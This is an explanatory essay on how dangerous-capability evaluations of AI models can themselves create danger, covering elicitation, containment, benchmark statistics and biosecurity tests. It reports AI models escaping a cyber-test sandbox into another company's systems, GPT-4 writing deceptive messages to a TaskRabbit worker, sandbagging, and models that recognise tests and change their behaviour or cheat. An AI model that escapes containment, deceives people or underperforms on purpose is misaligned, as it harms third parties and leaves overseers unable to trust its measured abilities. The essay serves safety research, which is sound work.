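# When measuring a dangerous AI capability creates the danger being measured

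## What these tests are for and how they can cause harm

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, making a biological or chemical weapon, or manipulating people in conversation. Developers need such tests because they do not fully control what a general-purpose model learns. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) warned that a company could train a model skilled in deception, hacking or weapons design without intending to. The paper separated tests of what a model can do from "alignment evaluations", which test whether it is inclined to use its abilities for harm. Even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if its user is malicious.

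*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a skill as dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a believable path to harm. A model that can explain uranium enrichment doesn't provide the centrifuges, so it may matter a great deal to a state laboratory and hardly at all to a person working alone.

A tester can find out whether a model has a harmful ability only by getting the model to use it or do something close to it. The result is most informative when the test conditions resemble a real attacker's. But a test that closely resembles an attack can also do some of the same damage, or leave behind something a later attacker could use.

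### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers test their own models, which Shevlane and colleagues considered irreplaceable because a company's researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders usually get. Outsiders also run tests. In 2023 ARC Evals, the evaluation team of a non-profit research centre, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. The United Kingdom has a state institute for this work. The European Union has a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act, and its signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). They are exempt if the model has already been shown to be comparably safe or if a reasonable search turns up no evaluator.

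Shevlane and colleagues wanted models tested throughout their development and use. Developers would first study smaller models for early warnings, then test the large one at intervals during training and again before release. They would test it again after release because users discover new uses and companies attach new tools. Shevlane and colleagues added that a model used only inside the company, for instance to write its code, might need testing too.

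A worrying result can delay or stop a training run, keep a model off the market, restrict who may use it, or oblige the company to guard it better against theft. Several companies have tied such decisions to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give significant help with a potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapon to people who have only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For models at that level, the company plans to filter dangerous requests, control who gets exemptions from the filters, and protect against theft. The chief executive and a designated officer make the final judgment on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what follows for release.

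These commitments have loosened somewhat. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of the policy to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The company now separates what it will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations if other companies do not. Test results still inform its decisions, so a score that is too low can lead it to release a dangerous model with too little protection.

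### Why drawing out an ability strains the walls around it

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through tools, prompts, computing budget or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats it as the guard against underestimating what a model can do. Phuong (2024), in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's test suite, reported that a few weeks of deliberate elicitation had raised scores by about 30%.

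How much effort testers should put into drawing out a model's abilities depends on who might misuse it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories of the European code must match their elicitation to the capabilities of potential misusers. The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one kind of adversary, a non-state outside threat, as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to a million euros and their own attack infrastructure. A test that gives a model one attempt and no tools will not reveal what such a team could get out of it. Developers' practice varied in late 2025. OpenAI reported giving its model twelve attempts at some hacking tasks and Google DeepMind reported between ten and fifty, while the Future of Life Institute found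 no mention of elicitation by Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

Elicitation fidelity is how closely a test's conditions and effort match those a capable attacker would have. It is in tension with containment, which means everything that keeps a test's effects inside the test, such as network limits, monitoring, secrecy and supervision.

A cyber example shows how the two conflict. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network. In the mildest version of the test, the model has no tools and only answers written questions about network security. Its answers can't affect any machine, but a good score doesn't show that it could carry out an intrusion. So the tester gives it a command line and a capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The exercise runs in a sandbox,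 an isolated computing environment where the model's actions should have no outside effect.

A real intruder would still have more resources than the test provides. He could search the internet, download software, work for days, retry after failing, and use a model with its refusals removed. The tester can add each of these, but each adds risk. Internet access gives the model a connection outside the sandbox. Longer runs and repeated attempts give it more chances to find a fault in the sandbox. Removing refusals takes away one safeguard that might have stopped the model.

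Cyber testing has a further problem that other tests don't, because the skill being measured is also the skill needed to escape the sandbox. The tester wants to measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and the sandbox is itself a computer system. The stronger the model, the more the result matters and the less the tester can rely on the sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and got into another company's systems. CSIS concluded that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises, and that after such failures they should not try to.

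### The drug-discovery case of 2022

The best-known example of a test that produced something dangerous comes from chemistry. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses AI software to propose new medicines. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company to speak about how others might misuse such software. To find out, Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, took their program, which normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic, and set it to look for them instead.

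In less than six hours, the software had listed 40,000 molecules that met the team's criteria. They included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than the known ones. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina said the work had felt "a little surreal" because it differed so little from the company's ordinary business. The two men wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program. They did not narrow the list further, and they did not make or test any of the molecules.

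They did publish, with two co-authors, in a 2022 commentary titled "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery". The printed text leaves out details of the approach, though the journal's reviewers could see them. According to slides from a later talk by Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the Swiss laboratory behind the conference reviewed the manuscript before submission, the authors censored themselves, and the editor and reviewers then cut more.

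Software predicted that the new molecules on the list of 40,000 would be toxic, but nobody has checked this in a laboratory. The list also includes known agents, which gives some reason to trust the search as a whole but is not evidence about any particular new molecule. Nor does the list show that anyone could make the substances, keep them stable or use them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what looks possible in theory has repeatedly failed in practice, and that regulation based on this evidence could be premature. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought the method's speed could still reduce the time needed to develop a weapon.

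The narrower finding has held up better. According to a 2026 review of cancer-drug design, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the experiment showed how easily someone can turn a therapeutic program toward harm, and this holds whether or not the listed molecules are toxic. That seems right. It also means that leaving out the technical details could protect only part of what was sensitive, because the general press reported worldwide that a program could be misused this way. The publicity also had benefits. Ekins briefed White House officials and spoke at a workshop linked to the international chemical weapons inspectorate. In the slides, Ekins nevertheless asks whether the work should have been done at all, and recommends weighing benefit against risk before starting.

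### Five ways a test can create danger

Two texts described this problem for general-purpose AI models in 2023. Shevlane and colleagues included a passage on the hazards of their own proposal. In *Improving the safety of AI evals*, a forum post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) listed six risks they thought the field was neglecting. The two lists only partly overlap. Together with current testing practice, they show five ways a test can cause harm.

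The most direct way a test can cause harm is that the run itself harms outsiders. During the 2023 tests of GPT-4, ARC used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues gave this as a mild case, along with distress to hired participants. Their extreme case was a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet, which could end with the model doing so. This kind of harm matters most in cyber tests, where a command that reaches a machine outside the sandbox is a real attack whatever the tester intended. It is also serious in persuasion tests. In the studies that Phuong described, a model talks to a human participant and tries to win their trust, plant a falsehood or talk them into something against their own interest. If it succeeds, the participant has been misled. Consent and a careful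 explanation afterwards reduce the harm, but the tester cannot remove it entirely, because the effect on the participant is what the test measures.

In biology, a test run on a computer is much less likely to hurt anyone directly, because a model that writes text has no materials or laboratory. The concern is what the test leaves behind. Graders need correct answers on file to mark against, and a correct answer to a dangerous question is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Laboratory tests could leave hazardous objects too. Cyber tests produce hazardous information when a model finds an unknown flaw in real software, but the software's owner can usually repair the flaw once told of it, and there is no equivalent repair for a workable weapon design. Even a test result without the answers may be sensitive. Shevlane and colleagues recalled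 the remark that in the 1940s the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it was possible.

Another danger is the model the tester has to use. Refusals and filters hide what a model could do for someone who got round them, so testers often use a reduced-safeguard model, which has some or all of its refusals, filters or monitoring switched off. Anthropic has reported using versions without refusals in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European code gives outside evaluators access to the versions with the fewest safeguards, which improves the test but also lets more people reach the riskiest version. A thief or disloyal employee who obtained it would not need to defeat any filter. Sometimes the tester also makes the model more capable by training it further on the dangerous task. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished routine further training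 from work original enough to count as research, which they thought was arguably comparable to "gain-of-function" experiments, in which virologists give a virus new abilities to study them. The danger of such a model being stolen or misused matters in both cyber and biology, and probably most in biology, where a stolen model could go on giving advice for years.

Participants in some tests also learn skills that they keep afterward. To find out whether a model helps beginners, researchers must let beginners try the task, as in uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a model. Biology is again the main worry, because a lack of practical know-how is one of the remaining obstacles to misuse. This matters less in cyber, where people already do hacking exercises for training and entertainment.

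Finally, publishing a test can cause harm. Other people can train their own models on a published set of dangerous questions and borrow the methods that drew out the answers. Developers may do the same with no bad intent. Mckernon and Shovelain worried that a test of a dangerous ability gives developers a target to improve against. The risk is greatest for hacking tests, because a program can check automatically whether the solver found the hidden text, which makes a good test nearly a training exercise already. Scores alone can also do harm. Shevlane and colleagues feared that a company that saw a rival's results would realise it was behind and cut corners on safety to catch up. They also foresaw developers training models to pass the tests, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and suggested keeping some tests private, although outsiders cannot check a test they have never seen.

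### Early advice on safer testing

Mckernon and Shovelain proposed getting as much information as possible for each unit of risk. Before each test, testers would ask whether a safer one would be informative enough. They would start with cooperative models, and move on to hostile ones only in small steps or with great confidence in the containment. Mckernon and Shovelain compared this to trying out prison restraints on someone who does not want to kill you. They also argued that ordinary security testing is a poor guide, because a company that hires people to attack its own network relies on their good faith, and a tester may have no grounds to trust an AI model in that way. The test can even help create the adversary, since the prompts, tools and environment that the tester supplies change what the model can do.

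The advice suits tests of whether a model would escape or deceive on its own initiative, but it helps less with tests for misuse. A correct and dangerous procedure is just as dangerous when a well-behaved model writes it, so testing that model before a hostile one does not make the test safer. Testers instead have to limit the task, the model's access or what is shared outside the test, and most such limits make the test less realistic. In a single table of desirable qualities, Shevlane and colleagues asked that evaluations reveal hidden abilities, using further training if needed, and that they introduce no unacceptable risk. They did not say how much of one a tester should give up for the other.

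## Why a low score can understate the danger

A model that breaks into a test network without having seen the solution is clearly able to do so. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the tools, instructions and number of attempts it was given, and someone with better tools or more patience might still get it to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued on these grounds that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. Testers have no principled way of telling whether they have found everything the model can do.

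Even as a lower bound, a score is reliable only for the conditions of the test. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of security questions correctly will probably do about as well on similar questions, but a real attack doesn't consist of such questions. A failure after months of effort by a skilled team is also much stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability than a failure on one quick attempt. How far anyone can trust a low score therefore depends on what might have held the model back.

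### What can hold a score down

Poor tools can greatly lower a model's score. In one 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory errors in a published security benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Barnett and Thiergart cite this case as a warning, but the model is now old and gains that large are not typical. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried several additional ways to improve the performance of the company's gpt-oss model on hacking tasks (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025), and none raised its score by more than four percentage points. Most of its failures came from general mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. The team acknowledged that more elaborate tools might still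 have helped.

More computing power doesn't always help either. Wallace and colleagues had the model answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, but the scores did not improve.

Refusals can hide an ability completely. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored above 20%, the estimated level of human experts. The released version had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals did not raise its scores on them.

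Some refusals remain even when a developer has switched the safeguards off. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a reduced-safeguard version of Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs in a simulated sandbox-escape test. Excluding refusals, AISI found that 45% of the model's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm. If the model refused equally often in that sandbox, counting refusals as failures would have lowered the result to about 16%.

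A proxy task, a safer task used in place of the dangerous one, can also mislead. If it is too easy, strong models all score near the maximum, and the score stops rising while the dangerous ability keeps growing. If it measures a skill that the dangerous task doesn't require, a model can fail it and still be dangerous. In OpenAI's study, the modified model beat the experts on long written answers but fell well short of them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. A developer that had run only one of these tests would have formed a very different impression of the model depending on which one it ran.

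Sometimes a model scores low because the test is broken. AISI once ran a cyber capability test that its staff had misconfigured, making it impossible to solve, so a model's failure on it was no evidence about its ability.

### Ten failures in ten runs

Suppose a tester runs a model ten times on the same hacking task and it fails every time. The score is 0%, but the true success rate could be well above that. If the true rate is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.26, so the 95% upper limit on the model's success rate is about one in four.

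A model with a true success rate of 3% fails all ten runs with probability 0.97^10, or about 74%, so the tester will usually see no successes. Someone who tries 100 times fails every time with probability 0.97^100, or about 5%, and so succeeds at least once about 95% of the time. To rule out a 3% success rate with 95% confidence, the tester would need 99 failures in a row. Ruling out a 1% rate would take 299. Every extra run costs money and, in a cyber test, adds risk.

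These figures assume that each run has the same chance of success, regardless of how the other runs turn out. In practice, runs often fail for the same reason. If a model fails because it lacks a tool, a hundred more runs without that tool will fail too, while an attacker who has it may succeed on the first try. An attacker who learns from each failure could also do better than the formula predicts.

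Across a whole set of tasks, repeated attempts may help less than the formula predicts, because the model may hardly ever solve some of them. Wallace and colleagues estimated, by extending a curve fitted to their scores, that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking tasks. They thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws. On a live system, needing so many would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed.

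### How far estimates fall behind

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, applied similar reasoning to a whole programme of tests on ever stronger models. They place danger on a single scale, and each test targets one level of it. The true danger level of whichever model is newest rises over time, and nobody observes it directly. Testers estimate it as the highest level that any of their tests has detected.

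Test sensitivity is the rate of detection at each capability level. It is high where testers have many good tests and low where they have few. The chance of missing a model that has passed a danger threshold is e^(−A), where A is the area under the sensitivity curve between the threshold and the model's true level. The chances of missing multiply, as they do with repeated runs, so each well-tested stretch of that range makes a miss less likely.

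In the simplest illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. Two test programmes are identical except that one is four times as sensitive as the other. The more sensitive programme detects the crossing half a step late on average. The less sensitive one detects it a step and a half late on average, and has a just under 10% chance of never detecting it. A sensitivity of 0.5 gives roughly that chance, since A is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 over the five units above the threshold, and e^(−2.5) is about 8%.

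Bova and colleagues then let both programmes run short of tests above level 6, where sensitivity drops to 0.1. For the weaker programme, A shrinks to 0.9 and the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 40%. The better programme still misses it only about 10% of the time, because it tests thoroughly between levels 5 and 6. If the threshold lies in the thinly tested range, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

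While sensitivity is constant, the estimate's average shortfall from the truth settles at 1 divided by the sensitivity. Once the tests become sparser, the shortfall grows with each advance in the models. The testers may then see measured dangerous ability level off and be unable to tell whether progress has slowed or their tests have stopped detecting it.

As a remedy, Bova and colleagues propose dividing a limited budget between tests just beyond the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. Testers who concentrate on the first group can fall steadily behind, while those who watch only for a distant threshold may get no warning as models approach it. Testers who start late must build more tests in less time and know less about how fast danger has been rising.

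The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues think their stronger assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They examined two published test programmes and found it hard to work out the sensitivity of either. Their model also excludes false alarms, because any test aimed above the true level automatically fails. This means the model assumes that the estimate is never too high, and its results concern only the size and timing of the error. They also treat new tests as independent of older ones. If a developer runs every test with the same weak tools, it could miss the same ability every time, and the chance of a miss would then be higher than the formula gives.

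### Assumptions that developers would have to defend

A regulator could at least require developers to state their assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that any developer who uses test results to argue that a model is safe should publish the assumptions behind the tests and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model, the developer would have to show that its testers had considered every relevant way the model could cause harm and had adequately drawn out its abilities. The developer would also have to show that a model that fails the proxy task cannot do the dangerous one, which is true only if the proxy measures something the dangerous task requires.

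To predict what the next model will do, the developer must also assume that milder abilities will appear as a warning before the dangerous ones, and that the gap will be wide enough for testers to notice in time. Some company policies rely on this gap as a safety buffer. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify either assumption rigorously, because nobody understands well enough how abilities arise in training.

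Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators halt development when the assumptions behind an evaluation are inadequately justified. Since they also hold that many of these assumptions cannot be well justified today, a strict regulator would have to stop much advanced AI work at once. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still accept the duty to disclose the assumptions. Outsiders could judge a low score far better if they knew, for example, that testers gave the model ten attempts and no internet access, and why the testers thought this was enough. Barnett and Thiergart would withhold details that might alert attackers to new methods.

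They consider the assumptions easier to defend for misuse by people than for harm a model causes on its own initiative. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a related distinction. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get out of a model by adding tools or training it further. The testers stand in for the adversary, and their result is convincing if they have more people and skill than the adversary. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outmatches the lone terrorists it represents.

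"Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates what might emerge from the model itself in new situations during use. The model could have an ability it did not show in the test, perhaps because it was holding back. Even a larger team of testers might miss it.

### A model made more dangerous in order to measure it

OpenAI's gpt-oss study is an ambitious attempt at the human-bounding kind. In August 2025 the company was preparing to release gpt-oss as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Developers of such models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to misuse because users can train the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained versions to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least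 a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers compared the biology and hacking versions of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On four further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. The hacking version scored below o3 throughout, and in simulated networks every model scored zero unless it received hints.

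The team also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability already freely available. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the testing and concluded that the modified versions did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI released the unmodified model.

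The study deals well with refusals, which would otherwise have hidden much of the model's biological ability. It is less convincing as an estimate of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training material was limited, that their tools were simple, and that an attacker might restore knowledge OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. They did not modify rival open models similarly, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which errs on the side of caution.

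A larger difficulty is that methods keep improving after a model is first tested. Redwood Research points out that a developer can repeat its tests as this happens, and respond to the results, as long as the model stays on the developer's servers. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer cannot take it back, and no team of testers can discover in advance everything that researchers will later learn to do with it.

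To get this estimate, OpenAI had to create the kind of model it was worried about. It did not release the modified versions and published only an outline of the method. The added danger was probably modest, because a capable attacker could attempt the same work after the release, and stealing a modified version would mainly have saved time. The danger would be greater with a closed and more powerful model, since outsiders would have no other way to obtain anything similar. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that a safety argument based on testers having better access than attackers fails if someone steals the model.

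### Models that recognise a test or hold back

Testers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately underperforms. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI findings from December 2025, reports that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so unprompted. Redwood Research suggests looking for suspicious patterns, such as a model that falls below the trend set by its predecessors or fails easy tasks while solving harder ones. Further training on the dangerous task may also bring the ability back, provided the model sandbags during that training too. A model that sandbags on only one especially important task could avoid this if the training set doesn't include that task.

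A model can hold back selectively only if it can tell when it is being tested, and recent models often suspect that they are. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网 reported that in AISI's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. That figure comes from alignment tests, so it does not measure how often models recognise capability tests, or how much they underperform on them.

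An alignment test works only if the model behaves as it would in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that a model which recognises the test and acts on that knowledge can behave differently from how it would in real use. In a capability test, however, the tester usually tells the model outright to solve the task, and a capture-the-flag task is plainly an exercise. Recognising a capability test lowers the score only if the model also has some reason to do badly.

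Other evidence, again from outside capability tests, confirms that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites Anthropic's own report that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of how the choices changed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. When Claude Fable 5.2 was told that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, its rate of cheating on the task fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version.

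A model that suspects it is being tested can also become less restrained. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified attacks on real people by reasoning, on poor grounds, that they were simulated. A model that thinks nothing is at stake might therefore show more of its hacking ability in a test than it would elsewhere. Test recognition is a plausible cause of underestimation, but none of these studies shows how much it lowers capability scores.

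Containment can make the problem worse. An invented company on a sealed network may contain many clues that it is a test, and the most direct way to remove them is to use real data, real services or a real outside connection. In its case study, AISI took a safer approach: it collected records of its own staff using Claude for ordinary coding work and compared them with test scenarios, to find out whether the task or the surrounding environment revealed that the scenario was a test.

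## Question sets and harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology

A cyber tester can let a model attack a fictional company, but biology has no equivalent, because a dangerous virus grown for a test is still dangerous. According to *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, scientists can do almost all biological research with minimal risk to society, but work on the worst pathogens can expose the public to accidents or misuse. If a model succeeded in a test that involved making such a pathogen, the tester would also have a record of a working procedure for making it.

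Testers therefore divide the task and examine the parts they can make safe. They ask a model written questions, have people plan an experiment with its help, give it design and programming tasks on a computer, or carry out its instructions in a laboratory with harmless materials. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with a combination of expert probing, two trials of how much the model helped people, and automated tests. Each substitute leaves out part of what a weapon-maker would have to do, so its value depends on whether a model that does well on it would also do well on the real task.

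### Questions next to the dangerous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) explain in *The WMDP Benchmark* that developers kept their own tests private, which made it hard for outsiders to study how to reduce the danger. The set they describe cost more than $200,000 to develop and has 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them on biology.

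Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard and drew their questions from the middle one. The lowest level is general science, which a model should keep. The highest is knowledge that would directly enable an attack, such as instructions for producing smallpox. Experts first described how an attacker might get from an idea to a weapon. They then wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous knowledge, lies close to it or forms one component of it. They left out some areas of biology that they thought nobody should list in public, and they limited what they included about releasing a pathogen.

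The team then had at least two experts from different organisations check each question for quality, and dropped any that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two further experts judged the sensitivity of every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls.

The remaining questions test knowledge. Li and colleagues thought a model with a low score probably lacked the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that a high score did not make a model dangerous, because it might be unable to combine the facts into a working procedure. In 2024, the small open models Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B scored 65.5% and 76.3% on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. Those scores left limited room for the test to measure later progress.

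A low score has become harder to interpret too. Li and colleagues also meant WMDP as a target for "unlearning", further training intended to remove a body of knowledge from a model. Their method lowered both models' biology scores to about 30%. Someone with a copy of an open model could still train the knowledge back in, so the low score may not last after release.

Li and colleagues also tested the same two models on 122 biology questions they had filtered out as too sensitive to publish. Each model did about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is a rare direct check that safer questions can stand in for more dangerous ones. But it covers only two models, and both question sets were multiple-choice, so it shows only that one kind of knowledge is correlated with another.

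### Practical virology, and what the latest scores can show

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closer to laboratory work. Its questions, some of which include images, cover methods and troubleshooting, such as working out why an experiment failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The non-profit SecureBio does not release the set openly.

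In the recommended format, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct one and no incorrect one. Four statements allow 16 selections and ten allow 1,024, so guessing rarely succeeds. The format gives no credit even to a model or person who knows most of an answer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) cites the original 2025 results as showing that models already outperformed human experts.

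Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for 13 models, including the company's own Beam, on four written tests. One is the second version of the virology test, from July 2026, limited to the 107 of its 279 questions that need no images. The other three cover routine molecular biology, advanced research problems with free-form answers, and laboratory work with human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons.

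| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Best model | Beam, with rank among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% | 48.5% (8th) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 47.9% | 37.9% (8th) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% | 52% (joint 3rd) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% (1st) |

Even the best models get around 40% or more of the answers wrong on these tests, so a much stronger model would stand out. But the tests can barely rank today's leaders. The top five models on the pathogen test are within one percentage point of each other, which is one question in a hundred. The leader on the virology test is 4.4 points ahead of Beam, or fewer than five questions. With so few questions, a slightly different selection could change the order.

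Comparison with experts no longer separates the models either, since all 13 beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, with the weakest at 48.3%. It was always an awkward measure of practical ability. A virologist who gets 21% of these questions right can still run experiments, even though a model that cannot handle a test tube gets 52% right, because lab work depends mostly on something other than knowing these answers.

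The comparison could also hide differences for two reasons. Reflection AI tested only open-weight models, so the figures don't show where the leading closed models stand. On the virology and pathogen tests, it marked any answer that didn't match the answer key as wrong without recording refusals, so refusals may have lowered some scores.

### Plans on paper and designs on a computer

A planning exercise tests whether someone can put many pieces of knowledge together in the right order, while a written question tests one piece. Planning exercises avoid the dangers of laboratory work, but a good plan for making a pathogen is itself hazardous. They also don't measure practical skill, access to materials or experience in recovering when something goes wrong.

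In one trial, Reflection AI gave 20 people without a science education five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, half of them using Beam and half a rival model, Kimi K3. An expert gave 17 of the 20 plans a score of zero, although both models had beaten the expert reference on all four written tests. The trial was very small and had no group working without a model, so it cannot show how much either model helped. It does show that beginners can still produce poor plans when using a model that outscores experts on written tests.

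Computer tasks let the model do more of the work itself. *ABC-Bench* has three, each corresponding to a step someone might take to acquire hazardous DNA: designing short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join together, disguising a sequence from the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders, and writing a program for a laboratory robot. Nobody orders or makes any DNA in the scored tests.

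*Protein design, generative AI and biological security* argues that design software poses no risk in itself, and that the risk arises only once someone produces the proteins. This is true of accidents but less convincing for misuse, because someone else could later produce a protein designed during a test.

Liu and colleagues paid biologists with programming experience to attempt the same tasks, with up to five hours per task and no AI help. The biologists averaged 33% on designing pieces of DNA, 22% on disguising a sequence and 20% on programming the robot. One of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94%, 78% and 100%. Liu and colleagues doubt that the biologists showed their full ability. The tasks required code, but biologists normally design DNA with a dedicated tool or by hand, and some of their mistakes were programming errors.

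Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the disguising task, even though the wording hid its purpose. Liu and colleagues excluded refused attempts, so these models have no score on the task that matters most for misuse. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, refused nothing and scored 39%.

The DNA-design task is already too easy to measure further progress well. When Reflection AI ran it with ten target sequences and three attempts at each, 11 of the 13 models solved every target at least once.

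### Keeping questions and answers secret

Researchers withhold some test questions and answers because they can be information hazards. Li and colleagues withheld their 122 sensitive questions. Liu and colleagues published their results but omitted the instructions for the disguising task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners worked through several biology tests, so the researchers had to show them the questions and get their agreement not to share any.

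Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train models to the test, but it can hide flaws in the test. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes tests on DNA and protein sequences that a model could pass using simple statistics, such as sequence length. Outsiders are more likely to find such a flaw if they can see the questions.

Withholding information can also make a test less accurate. For its planning trial, Reflection AI worked with a firm that drew up a scoring sheet of 14 things a successful plan should contain. The firm deliberately left several important items off the sheet because a complete list would itself have been a guide. This makes the sheet safer to keep and share, but a plan that lacks those items loses no marks, so an unworkable plan can score better than it should.

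### Redesigned proteins, on the screen and in the laboratory

Two linked studies show what can change when researchers move from a computer to a laboratory. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to look for sequences that resemble known toxins or viruses. In Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, project leader Eric Horvitz said that he and Bruce Wittmann had found that AI design tools could rewrite toxic proteins so that the software failed to recognise them, while preserving their structure "and potentially their function".

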